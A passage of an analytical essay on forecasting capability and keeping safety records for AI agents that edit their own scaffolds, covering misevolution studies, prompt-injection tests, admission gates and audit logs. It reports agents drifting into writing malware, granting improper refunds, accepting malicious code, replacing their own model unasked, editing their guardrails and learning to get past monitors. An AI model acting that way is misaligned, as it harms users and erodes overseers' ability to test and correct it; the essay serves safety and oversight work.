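Suppose time horizons double every D months from one release to the next. After t months, the trend has multiplied the horizon by 2^(t/D). If a new scaffold multiplies one model's horizon by k, then setting the two equal and solving for t gives

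months of trend = D × log2(k)

Suppose an agent completes four-hour tasks half the time, and a change to its scaffold raises that horizon to six hours, so k = 1.5. If horizons double every four months, the change is equivalent to 4 × log₂(1.5), or about 2.3, months of model progress. A change that cuts the horizon by a fifth (k = 0.8) is equivalent to losing about 1.3 months.

The k in this formula has to be calculated from two measurements of time horizon. A rise in a benchmark score from 50% to 60% can't be used directly, because the same ten points could mean a small or a large change in the length of task the agent can complete.

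The measurements are also imprecise. METR estimates a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is 4.7 times the bottom, which the formula converts to almost nine months of trend when D = 4. Two separate estimates this wide would not reveal a gain of 1.5 times. However, much of the uncertainty is shared across models. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critical post about the chart, someone at METR explains that the uncertainty comes largely from the choice of tasks, so differences between models are more certain than the ranges suggest. The same should be true of two scaffolds tested on the same tasks. The commenter also concedes that METR has too few long tasks, and that the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was already beyond what METR could measure accurately.

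The trend itself needs care, because it already contains some scaffold progress. Engineers improved their scaffolds during the same years in which the models improved, so part of each past doubling came from H. A forecaster who extends the trend and then adds a scaffold gain on top may count the same progress twice. One correction is

forecast = last point × 2^(t/D) × (k / k_trend)

where k_trend is the scaffold gain that the trend already includes for the period. Say the forecast is for six months ahead. With D = 4, the trend gives a factor of 2.8. Multiplying by a scaffold gain of 1.5 gives 4.2. But if scaffolds usually contribute a factor of 1.2 every six months, only 1.5/1.2 = 1.25 of the gain is new, and the forecast should be 3.5.

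The right value of k_trend depends on which scaffolds produced the data points. It is close to 1 for Pimpale and colleagues' low-elicitation forecast, because every model ran in the same scaffold. It could be much larger for their high-elicitation forecast, which mixes old and new scaffolds. METR's series is probably closer to the low-elicitation case, because its scaffolds are simple and METR hasn't tuned them to particular models.

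This applies to forecasts of the best system available at a future date. If the agent's model won't change before then, the release trend doesn't apply, and the forecast is the last measured horizon times the expected k. Converting k to months is still a useful way to convey its size.

### Compute-equivalent gain

An older method converts scaffold gains into training computation. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define the *compute-equivalent gain*, or CEG, of an improvement made after a model's initial training:

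1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of computation C.
2. Add the improvement and measure again.
3. Estimate how much training computation, C′, a model would need to reach the second result without the improvement.
4. CEG = C′ / C

If a better prompt helps a model as much as five times the training would have, its CEG is 5. These are some of their estimates:

| Improvement | CEG | Extra training | Cost of each answer |
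|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| LATS, a scaffold that makes the model an agent | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, search and other tools | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% of the original | Unchanged |
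| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% of the original | 200 times |

Only the first three leave the weights unchanged. Most of the figures are lower bounds because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and instead looked for published cases in which an improved model beat a larger one without the improvement. They have little confidence in any single estimate and point out that these gains tend to be narrow, while the gains from more training are broad.

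The table is now mostly history. Step-by-step reasoning is standard, so nobody can add its gain to a current model a second time.

A CEG can also be expressed as years of growth in training computation. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation used to train language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that rate, a CEG of 5 equals one year of growth, and a CEG of 10 equals log(10)/log(5), or about 1.4 years. These figures overstate the lead because training methods also improved during those years and would have produced part of the gain without extra computation.

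Ord also cites a rule of thumb that using ten times as much computation to answer a question can help as much as using 3 to 10 times as much computation in training, although the benefit often levels off after a few more tenfold increases. LATS used about 80 times as much computation per answer, which by that rule could produce a CEG of between 8 and 80 on its own. The estimated CEG for LATS was "more than 10", so little of its gain may come from clever design. However, the rule comes from a 2023 study, so it isn't specific evidence about scaffolds built three years later.

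Forecasting these gains requires a rate of improvement over time. Eli and Joel tried to estimate one for SaferAI, an organisation that works on measuring AI risk, by extending Davidson and colleagues' analysis. They called their results "very rough estimates" and concluded that the data wasn't good enough. They most wanted to know how well different improvements combine. Goemans and colleagues are similarly cautious, and consider gains from extra computation easier to extrapolate than gains from better scaffolds.

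### Forecast the effect of one edit

In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026) try to forecast over a much shorter horizon, predicting what a proposed edit to the scaffold will do before anyone tests it. They add a forecaster to Hyperagents, the system in which a meta agent edits a program that includes itself.

1. The meta agent drafts an edit to a copy of an earlier agent, the parent.
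2. The forecaster, a program that calls a language model with fixed weights, reads the draft, the parent's code and results, and the history of past edits. For each coding task it gives a probability for four outcomes: the agent solves it, produces a patch that fails the tests, doesn't finish, or finishes without a patch.
3. The average probability of success is the predicted score. The system corrects it for the forecaster's recent tendency to guess too high or too low. If the result is below the parent's actual score, the meta agent sees the forecast and may revise the draft once.
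4. The system tests the edited agent whatever the forecast was, and saves the forecast next to the result.

Every five rounds, the meta agent may also rewrite the forecaster. The new version replaces the old one only if it would have predicted the next five edits better.

Xie and colleagues score the coding forecasts with the Brier loss:

loss = Σ (p_c − o_c)²

Here p_c is the probability given to outcome c, and o_c is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a blind guess that gives each of the four outcomes 25% scores 0.75. In the one case where Xie and colleagues report absolute figures, rewriting the forecaster reduced its loss from 0.617 to 0.595, which is better than blind guessing but still too inaccurate to rely on by itself.

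The forecaster improved with experience. On a fixed set of past edits, the final version's loss was 8.7% to 24.4% lower than the first version's, depending on the subject. In coding, 19 of 28 rewritten forecasters beat the one in use. In a joint test on paper review and robotics, giving the forecaster the code change cut its loss by about 16%, a surprisingly modest effect, so much of its skill must come from the parent's record.

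The system with the forecaster also found better agents. On 166 coding tasks kept out of the search, the selected agents solved 13.3 percentage points more than the starting agent, compared with 5.4 points without a forecaster. But a full run with the forecaster used 170 million tokens instead of 49 million, and the meta agent got to reconsider many of its drafts. For a fairer comparison, Xie and colleagues let the meta agent revise every draft without a forecast. With equal token budgets, the forecasting system's average best score over the run was 1.2 points higher, with a 95% interval from −6.3 to 4.8, so the benefit may come from reconsidering drafts.

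One example shows how forecasts like this could help an overseer. An edit had broken the program by leaving some instructions outside their quotation marks. The forecaster gave an 88% chance that every task would end unfinished, and the meta agent repaired the edit before the test. This is encouraging because Lin and colleagues had found that their own system's predictions failed to identify the tasks an edit would break, but a syntax error is about the easiest kind of damage to foresee.

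### Forecast where the agent is heading

An agent that learns on the job goes through a long series of such changes, and each copy may go through a different series. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues therefore argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that evaluators should study the path an agent takes as well as its condition at release. They describe an agent's condition by its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do). Testing every copy after every change would be ideal but isn't feasible, so they propose two tools.

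The first is a sandbox in which many copies of the agent go through long series of sessions before release. Evaluators write some of the sessions, simulated users supply others, and in some the agent chooses what to do next. At intervals, the evaluators pause the agent's learning and test it. The results show which conditions the agent can reach and how often.

The second is a monitor trained on those records. It predicts how an agent will perform on later tests from the agent's present state and the inputs it is about to receive. Once the agent is in use, the monitor can warn that a particular copy is likely to change in a harmful way, while there is still time to intervene.

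Pacchiardi and colleagues see two possible obstacles. One is sensitivity to small differences. In a chaotic system such as the weather, two nearly identical starting points move apart exponentially. If a difference of size ε grows at a rate λ, it reaches a size Δ that matters after

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε)

and no forecast is much use beyond T. Better measurement helps very little. If differences between two copies doubled with each update, measuring their starting state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only log2(10), or about 3.3 updates.

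The other obstacle is that an agent may have several possible end states. Each of these *attractors* draws in the paths that start near it, so following one path may never reveal the others. A memory store could behave this way, because what an agent has already saved affects what it retrieves and then what it saves next. Sandbox tests can therefore prove that a problem exists, even from one bad path, but they can't rule one out. If every copy in the sandbox settles into good habits, the tests may still have missed the inputs that lead elsewhere.

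We don't yet know whether real agents have either problem, and Pacchiardi and colleagues don't report any experiments. Ursekar and colleagues ran two searches with the same set-up and got very different results, which gives some reason to worry about the first problem, although a few large strokes of luck could also explain the difference. An operator can get a rough answer by starting several copies from the same state and measuring how quickly their scores spread out. Once the spread is as large as the change the operator cares about, a single forecast for all the copies is no longer useful.

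Developers could also build agents that are easier to forecast. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest update rules that make different learning paths converge, limits on how much experience an agent may accumulate, and a switch that pauses or reverses learning when the monitor can no longer predict it.

### Does the model limit what a scaffold can add?

If fixed weights put a ceiling on an agent's capability, a forecaster can cap the forecast there. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that they do. It says that a scaffold searches among behaviours the model can already produce, so gains level off near the best of them, written V*(W) for weights W, and that only a change to the weights can raise V*. The paper finds that gains level off but acknowledges that its data doesn't show why. Repeated editing might stop producing gains for other reasons. To find out, researchers would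 have to hold a large model's weights fixed and vary the scaffold, an experiment the paper recommends but doesn't include.

Even if the ceiling exists, it is hard to locate. A scaffold can include a calculator, a search engine or a program that performs most of the task, so V* depends on the tools the agent may use as well as on W.

Test results are also mixed on whether stronger models need scaffolds less. If they do, forecasters could expect the gains from scaffolds to shrink with each release. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified fit that pattern, but those in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) don't. The study compares three scaffolds across five models on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. The researchers had recorded a prediction beforehand that more capable models would be less affected by the choice of scaffold. On the harder questions, however, that choice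 changed the score of Claude Opus 4.7 by as much as 28 points, and this model, the strongest from Anthropic in the study, gained the most from the elaborate scaffolds. Models from Google and OpenAI didn't show the same advantage on those questions. To reconcile such findings, Goemans and colleagues suggest that simple aids help less as models improve, while complex scaffolds may need a strong model before they help at all.

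In practice, an agent that edits itself may be limited by what it can invent. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 mini gained 0.17 in accuracy from scaffolds it built for itself, and considerably more from scaffolds built by stronger models. Its weights were the same in both cases, so they could support a considerably larger gain than it achieved with its own scaffolds. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a milder form of this limit in a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which still did better with developer-written procedures although it had the information and tools to work them out. The paper leaves open whether the procedures helped the agent use its information or just made it do more computation.

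A forecaster should distinguish how far an agent can improve itself from how far other people can improve it without changing its weights. An agent's self-improvement may stall early, but the same weights can do more than its record suggested once somebody adds a scaffold from a stronger model or a better editor is released. A plateau in self-improvement is therefore weak evidence about what other people could get from the model.

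### Do the gains compound?

Gains compound if each round of improvement makes the next one larger. Suppose the first round gains g and each later round gains c times as much as the one before. If c is below 1, the gains shrink and the total approaches g / (1 − c). For example, with a first gain of 10 points and c = 0.6, the total never exceeds 25 points. If c is 1, progress is steady. If c is above 1, progress accelerates, and a forecast based on the first few rounds will soon be far too low.

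Agents can evidently learn something about how to improve, but no experiment so far measures c directly. The best evidence that c could be large is that Hyperagents' evolved editing procedures still helped on a new subject. On a smaller scale, Xie and colleagues found that a forecaster evolved on paper review and robotics raised accuracy in grading mathematics by 4 percentage points over a fresh one.

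But c > 1 also requires the better editor to find a bigger improvement after the easy ones are gone. In Hyperagents' long runs, the experienced system's head start had almost disappeared by the end. The gains in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* also levelled off. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, parts of the scaffold that each helped alone interfered with one another when combined.

This evidence is limited because a score with a maximum of 100% has to level off eventually, even if the agent's ability is accelerating. Time horizons would be a better measure. A direct test would be to give an early editor and a late editor the same scaffold, tasks and budget, compare how much each improves the scaffold, and repeat this for several generations. Until someone runs that test, shrinking gains are the sensible default for a forecast of a few months, with some probability left for a sudden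 jump.

### What to put in the forecast

A forecast for an agent that may change between releases needs a range for each model, a stated scaffold budget and an expiry date.

The range has to be for a particular model because, as the GAIA results show, the same scaffold can help one model a great deal and another hardly at all. Forecasters should also specify whether the range covers the system as its operator runs it or the best system that someone could build on the model. Pimpale and colleagues drew a version of this distinction with their low and high forecasts, but one was too high and the other too low.

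The scaffold budget is the amount of effort the forecast allows for: tokens per task, number of attempts, rounds of editing, and any new tools or data. Without it, "this model can't do X" has no clear meaning. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports tests in which scaffolds on the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points in the share of tasks solved, but by up to 40 times in the tokens used per solved task. Goemans and colleagues describe a shift among developers from asking what a model can do to asking what someone could get from it with a given budget by a given date.

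The forecast's range determines its expiry date. Suppose an agent's horizon is now four hours and the forecast's upper bound is eight. If scaffold gains alone doubled the horizon every four months, as fast as the whole release trend, the agent would reach eight hours in four months. An expiry date three months away therefore leaves some margin. This is a rule of thumb, since a single good scaffold can produce a much faster jump on unfamiliar tasks.

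An entry might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| System tested | Named model version, saved scaffold version, 1 October |
| Measured 50% horizon | 4 hours |
| Forecast, same model | 80% chance of 3 to 8 hours on 1 January |
| Scaffold budget | 5 million tokens per task, one attempt, 20 rounds of editing, no new tools |
| Expires | 1 January, or as soon as the model, tools or budget change |

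METR has done something close to this. Its report on GPT-5 concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose certain serious risks, which is a forecast about systems that didn't exist yet. The forecast applied only to incremental development, so when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max arrived, METR checked whether there had been any important change in what the model had access to or how it was built and trained.

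Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer", meaning that protections start below the dangerous level of capability to leave room for improvements that nobody has made yet. This is another reason to look at the top of the range first. With a forecast like the one in the table, the operator would compare eight hours, rather than four, with the danger level. Developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice already have to make forecasts, and this format would make those forecasts easier to check afterwards.

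## Check safety and keep records as the agent changes

An agent can stay within its capability forecast and still become less safe. A model may refuse a harmful request when the prompt contains only that request, then accept it, with the same weights, when the prompt also contains notes about past successes. A safety test of (M, H) is therefore direct evidence only about (M, H), and each edit to H makes it weaker evidence about the current agent.

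### Four ways to become less safe

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use *misevolution* to mean that an agent's self-improvement causes unintended harm. They studied one route that changes the model's weights, retraining, and three that don't: saving memories, adding tools and rewriting the workflow.

The table shows the share of unsafe results, before and after the agent changed and again after the researchers tried a remedy.

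| Route | What the researchers counted | Before | After | With a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Unsafe answers from a 7-billion-parameter model that trained itself | Below 37.3% | 40.5% | 37.3% |
| Memory | Malicious programs written on request | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory | Actions against the interests of a user or company | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Tools | Unsafe reuse of a tool the agent wrote | No earlier version | 65.5% | Not tested |
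| Tools | Malicious outside code accepted (Qwen3-235B) | No earlier version | 92.7% | 31.0% |
| Workflow | Malicious programs written on request | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In the first memory experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned for fixing ordinary software. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them.

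The second memory experiment used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a history of past actions and feedback, followed by a new request. All seven models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, behaved safely without the history. When given the history, a service agent offered refunds that nobody had asked for, because refunds had earned high ratings, and a medical agent told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. The researchers wrote these histories to favour a bad shortcut, so the 71.8% shows how strongly a bad history can affect a model, not how often agents acquire one.

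They also let an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B build up its own history over 100 simulated rounds of customer service, giving it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, then suddenly collapsed. The logs included a recent case in which the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. In the self-training experiments, by contrast, safety declined gradually. An operator who tests a memory-keeping agent once a month could therefore get a good result just before a conversation that changes its behaviour.

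Shao and colleagues tested the tools that agents write by giving eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as extracting the files from an archive, and the agent could write a tool for it. The second was similar but had a hidden danger, such as an archive built to write a file outside the chosen folder. On average, the tool itself was flawed in 34.5% of cases. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. A scan of the tool's code would therefore have missed almost half of the unsafe cases.

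The workflow result is the least intuitive. An optimiser called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving a coding agent's workflow, and the final version made three independent attempts and combined them into one answer. The agent refused 36.3% of malware requests before the optimisation, which was already poor, and 5.6% afterwards, although nothing in the new workflow looks dangerous. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a malware request tends to be the most harmful. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents found much the same method, making several attempts and choosing the best, and it raised their scores.

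Most of the remedies were a sentence or two in the prompt. For memory, the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules. For outside code, they told it to assess a project's safety first. This helped most, but the agent still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects. For the model route, they used extra safety training, which didn't fully restore the original level of safety.

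### Newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeats several of these experiments on eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In customer service, the misleading histories raised the rate of unsafe responses from 0% or 10% to 90% or 100% in ten of the eleven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any of the four areas, with or without the histories.

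This is a partial replication, because the previous edition came from Shanghai AI Lab, where many of Shao's co-authors work, and the new one uses a similar set of 40 cases and the same AI judge. Claude's perfect result also needs some caution, because a model that fails 7% of the time would still pass all 40 cases about one time in twenty.

The remedies' effects varied widely between models and kinds of work. A safety reminder cut Gemini 3 Pro's acceptance of malicious outside code from 95% to 3%, but lowered Kimi K2's only from 88% to 87%. For GPT-5.2, a reminder about memory removed all the unsafe responses in sales and none in customer service. An operator can't assume that a safeguard tested on one model or kind of work will be as effective on another.

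*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with memories that mixed correct and misleading entries. The models answered three rounds of related requests, and each answer was added to the memory for the next round. When simulated users praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution, the average share of unsafe responses rose from 71.6% to 87.8%. Without that feedback, the share did not clearly rise from round to round.

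On requests for advice, Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsafe in 67.0% of first-round cases with the memory and 27.3% without it. On tasks that used tools, removing the memory made almost no difference for the two models tested that way. Qwen3-32B, for example, was unsafe in 77.1% of first-round cases with the memory and 78.3% without it. So the memory wasn't the main cause of the failures on tool tasks, and an operator who tested only the version with memory would have wrongly tried to fix the memory.

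Letting the agent correct its memory worked better than warning it with a safety prompt. On the advice requests, where the agent could also search the web, Gemini's unsafe share was 19.0% with memory correction and 46.0% with the safety prompt. Memory correction worked less well on tool tasks. It also gives the agent another way to edit itself, so the operator has to record those edits too.

Self-modification doesn't always make an agent less safe. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* also describes a 48-hour experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that keeps its core instructions in a "SOUL" file. The agents read and posted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite their own files. The researchers took the SOUL file that one agent had rewritten, gave it to four models, and tried 30 attacks that hid malicious instructions in web pages:

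| Model | Successful attacks, original file | Successful attacks, rewritten file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 10 |

A likely reason is that many popular Moltbook posts were about security, so the agents learned to be suspicious. The test covered only one rewritten file, not the other places where OpenClaw stores what it learns. Still, the result fits the other evidence, because in each experiment the direction of change depended on what the agent was rewarded for or exposed to.

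### Who makes the last correction

Developers usually give a model its safety training shortly before they freeze its weights. This is their last chance before release to correct anything harmful it learned earlier in training. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that developers lose this "last-mover advantage" when an agent keeps learning after release. The agent's work becomes another stage of training, which comes after the safety training and rewards the agent for doing well at its job. The essay compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time.

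The essay describes three consequences:

- *Safety tests become less informative.* Evaluators can invent a memory as large as one that builds up over months of work, but they would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect in it. Testing copies over many simulated sessions, as Pacchiardi and colleagues propose, addresses this only in part.
- *Filtering the training data protects less.* A developer may remove dangerous material before training, but an agent can learn it later. Someone could also feed it the material in pieces that each look harmless.
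- *Monitoring becomes harder.* If an agent sees how a monitor scores its work and learns from the scores, it is in effect practising how to get past the monitor.

A counterargument is that scaffold changes are mostly text and code, so an overseer can read a new memory, compare it with the old version and delete it. The essay describes the risks as much more severe when an agent's updates are unreadable and can take it arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested. It also lists readable memory as a benefit, because a monitor can see what the agent knows as well as what it does. An operator can also hold back an update until a monitor approves it, which restores a final chance to correct the agent before it uses what it has learned.

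That reply is convincing for a system whose operator performs the checks. But someone has to find the changes first, and OpenClaw stores what it learns in six forms, including logs, program code and skill files. Readable changes can also look harmless, as AFlow's workflow did, so reading them does not replace testing the agent. Text files are easy to copy, so harmful lessons can spread to other agents without anyone moving a large set of weights.

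An agent may also be able to edit the checks. Lin, Deng and colleagues point out that a permission rule or guardrail stored inside an editable scaffold is something else the agent can optimise. They tested Hermes, an open-source agent designed to evolve, and found that its security scanner stopped only 1 of 40 attacks that used the agent's own editing process. An operator can't assume the weights will stay fixed either. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) reports that a coding agent replaced its own model without being told to.

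### An operating procedure

To keep the last correction, an operator needs to know what changed, test the change before it affects real work, and be able to undo it. Shao and colleagues' deployment checklist covers much of this, and the steps below add detail from the other studies.

1. *Give every version an identifier.* A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a set of files into a short code, and changing one character produces a different code. The hash should cover the prompts, memory, tools, control code and permissions. The operator records it next to the exact model version. If memory changes all day, the operator can take a copy at set times and hash that.

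2. *Store the difference.* Save the old text next to the new text, with the reason for the edit and the name of the person or program that proposed it. A summary such as "improved customer handling" would hide a new rule about refunds.

3. *Run fixed safety tests.* These should include harmful requests, web pages with hidden instructions, and situations in which a shortcut earns praise. They should also include ordinary tasks from earlier work, since *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that agents got worse at simple tasks and algebra as they adapted to other work. The agent must not be able to read or edit the tests, or learn from the results.

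4. *Put an admission gate before real work.* An edit stays in a separate copy until it passes. An agent that learns constantly can collect its edits during the day, and the operator can test them together at night.

5. *Prepare a rollback.* Keep complete copies of versions that passed, and practise restoring one.

6. *Keep an audit log.* Record rejected edits as well as accepted ones, with their test results, and write the record before an edit takes effect.

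The number of tests matters. If an agent passes all n tests, its true failure rate could, at 95% confidence, still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n for large n

Ten tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 26%, and 300 with a rate of about 1%. These rates apply only if the tests are a fair sample of what the agent will face. Attackers will look for cases the tests leave out, so even 300 tests without a failure can't rule out a successful attack.

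Something other than the agent that wrote a tool needs to check it. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which agents write programs to block dangerous actions. More than 20% of these programs had security flaws when first written. After a separate auditing agent reviewed them and helped repair them, the share with flaws fell from 44.8% to 8.2% in one set of programming tasks and from 15.9% to 1.9% in one set of financial tasks. A language model judged which programs were flawed, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Scanning the code also can't catch the other problem Shao and colleagues describe, in which the agent misuses a sound tool. They proposed checking the tool again when the agent reuses it, which might catch such misuse, but they didn't test this.

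Rolling back an agent takes more than deleting a bad note, because the agent may already have used the note to write a skill, which will remain. Similarly, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that controls that stop a dangerous action usually leave in place the memory or workflow that led to it. Restoring a complete earlier copy is safer, but the agent loses any useful lessons it has learned since, and restoring it won't recover money the agent has already refunded.

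An agent's permissions should be stored outside its memory. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) cites a benchmark on false memories of authorisation, in which an agent remembers approval that nobody gave and acts on it. If a separate program holds the list of permitted actions, a false memory can't add to it.

### An admission gate at work

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, built such a gate for a simulated lender and measured what it let through. An automatic check flags customers for review based on matches to watchlists and on who owns the customer's company. When the regulator changes how it interprets the rules, the check starts to flag too many people. A program then proposes edits to the check, and the gate tests each one on past cases.

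An edit has to meet two conditions. First, it must clearly reduce the kind of error that prompted it. Let n be the number of past cases in which that error is possible, b the number of those cases the edit fixes, and c the number it newly gets wrong. The net improvement is

g = (b − c) / n

and the gate requires

g − 1.96 × √V > 0, where V = (b + c)/n² − (b − c)²/n³

V estimates how much g could vary by chance, so the first condition excludes small gains that may be luck.

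Second, the edit must not break much that already works:

(correct decisions the edit would make wrong) / (all correct decisions now) ≤ 0.005

The conditions are separate, so a large improvement can't compensate for too much damage.

One rejected edit shows why both conditions are necessary. The program proposed that the check stop treating an official watchlist designation as a reason to flag someone. In the 4,561 past cases where a false alarm was possible, this removed 287 false alarms and added 4. The net reduction of 283 was 6.2 percentage points, with an interval of 5.5 to 6.9, so the edit easily met the first condition. But it would also have reversed 864 (12.9%) of the 6,696 decisions that the check was getting right, mostly by clearing people it should have flagged. The limit is 0.5%, so the gate rejected the edit. It later admitted a different edit, which calculated ownership through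 the whole chain of companies and removed far more false alarms with almost no damage to correct decisions.

Akhtyamov ran the simulation 90 times with the gate and 90 times with a weaker check, which accepted any edit that reduced the errors visible in recent work:

| | With the gate | With the weaker check |
|---|---|---|
| Edits proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Edits admitted | 144 | 550 |
| Rejected for no clear improvement | 5,640 | 4,803 |
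| Rejected for damage to correct decisions | 1,665 | Not checked |
| Admitted edits that increased errors | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended with over 10% of necessary flags missed | 0 | 49 |

The weaker check failed because some errors were much easier to see than others. Analysts reviewed every flagged customer but only 5% of cleared ones, so they found every false alarm but overlooked most missed flags. The easiest way to reduce visible errors was to stop flagging people. In one group of ten runs, the system ended up missing 79.7% of the customers it should have flagged, although its false-alarm rate looked perfect. Many agents work under similar feedback, because customers complain about a refusal more readily than they report help they shouldn't have received.

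The gate also wrongly rejected the exactly correct edit 25 times. Nearly all of these rejections came in the hardest group of ten runs, where the right repair changed so many decisions that random noise alone pushed the damage above the 0.5% limit. Only five of those runs recovered. With a 1% limit, all ten did, and the gate still admitted no harmful edits. A strict gate can therefore leave a known fault in place, so a person needs to review rejected edits occasionally.

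A gate also depends on a correct answer key. When Akhtyamov kept the old regulatory interpretation as the key, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the correct one 470 times. Someone had to write the new rule before the system could adapt to it. Similarly, people have to decide what the agent should refuse and update the safety tests when that decision changes.

The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because Akhtyamov checked the admitted edits against past cases very similar to the ones the gate had used, with the same rule supplying the answers. An edit that passed one set was almost certain to pass the other. Separate cases from after the rule change are better evidence, and they also showed no increase in missed flags. But neither the agent nor the program proposing edits was a language model. The proposals came from a short list of possible changes, and the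 correct repair was always available. An agent that writes free text could produce edits with much less predictable effects. The gate also can't detect harm that nobody measures. For example, the simulated customers had no recorded sex or ethnicity, so the gate couldn't have detected discrimination.

The gate's log is a useful model for other systems. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, so removing or reordering a record breaks the chain. All 540 logs from the experiments, containing 43,814 records in total, passed a check for such breaks. A company that controls the whole log could still rewrite it from the beginning or cut off the end, so it should regularly give the latest hash to someone outside the company. Akhtyamov suggests that a fixed list of possible edits and a fixed gate could help a provider describe future changes in advance, as Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act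 allows.

### Which system did the evaluator test?

Good internal records help an outsider only if they connect to the system that people use. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports an audit of public documentation from 13 providers in 2026, of which seven develop models and six host them. None documented the full link between the model in a published safety evaluation and the one it serves to users. Across the providers, documentation didn't consistently include:

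- a version name for the exact thing that evaluators tested
- an identifier that users receive with the model's answers and can match to that version
- an account of which changes lead to a new evaluation, or limit what the old one covers

*Silent Updates* (2026) found no complete link at any of the nine companies it examined that serve their own models. Anthropic came closer on one count because it names the fixed version it evaluated, but an outsider still couldn't match that version to the answers its service gives. Both studies looked at what outsiders can verify, so the companies may keep better records internally.

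The 13-provider audit also tested some services directly. Behaviour varied with the language of the request, between hosts of the same DeepSeek V3 model, and over 30 days of repeated questions. The researchers couldn't tell from the outside what caused the differences.

An agent that edits itself needs a longer record than a model does, because the model's version identifies only half of the system. An outside evaluator would need at least this:

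| Record | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings, such as reasoning effort | The evaluator might mistake a silent update for an effect of the scaffold |
| Hash of the scaffold, with a saved copy | Nobody could tell whether the agent had edited itself since the test |
| Memory, tools and permissions on the test date | Two copies with the same product name could behave differently |
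| The supplier's filters, hidden prompts and content policy | A safe result might come from a filter that another host doesn't use |
| Responses from tools and websites during the test | A second evaluator couldn't tell a changed agent from a changed website |
| Test questions, number of runs, date and results | Nobody could repeat the test or judge its precision |

If the saved copy contains customers' private information or the company's code, the evaluator can run the tests on the company's own computers and publish only the hash. Later, the company can calculate the hash of the running system in front of an auditor. If the two hashes match, the running scaffold is the one the evaluator tested.

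The model is harder to verify when it runs on a supplier's servers. Akhtyamov's design doesn't protect against a supplier that changes the model while the scaffold stays the same. He suggests fixing the model version where the supplier allows it, and regularly sending a set of standard questions to see whether the answers change. If they do, that is a good reason to repeat the safety tests. Unchanged answers are only weak evidence that the model is the same, since an update may affect only requests the questions don't cover.

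If the supplier offers no reliable identifier, the evaluator can still publish a narrower claim, such as "this scaffold, connected to this service, produced these results between 1 and 3 October". A reader can then see what must have stayed the same for the results to apply today.

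## Work out which existing rules a change sets off

An operator that has tested its changed agent and kept good records still has to check whether the law requires more. Legislators wrote most of the relevant rules with a finished product or a new model in mind. A change that is neither may trigger a duty under one rule but not another. A hypothetical case shows where the rules differ.

### The test case

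A developer has trained a language model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million, so the strictest rules in both Europe and the United States apply to it. A customer rents the model and has built an agent on it to maintain the customer's computer network. In March, the agent solves 30 of the 100 tasks in a cyber-security test. By June it solves 60, because it has written and saved twelve tools for itself, including one that scans a network for weak points. Nobody has trained the model or released anything in the meantime.

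The developer runs a similar agent on its own network, and that agent has improved in the same way. Some rules treat the developer's agent differently from the customer's, so an overseer has to assess the two separately. For each rule, the overseer has to determine what triggers a duty, who bears it, and whether twelve new tools are enough to trigger it.

### Europe's rules for systems

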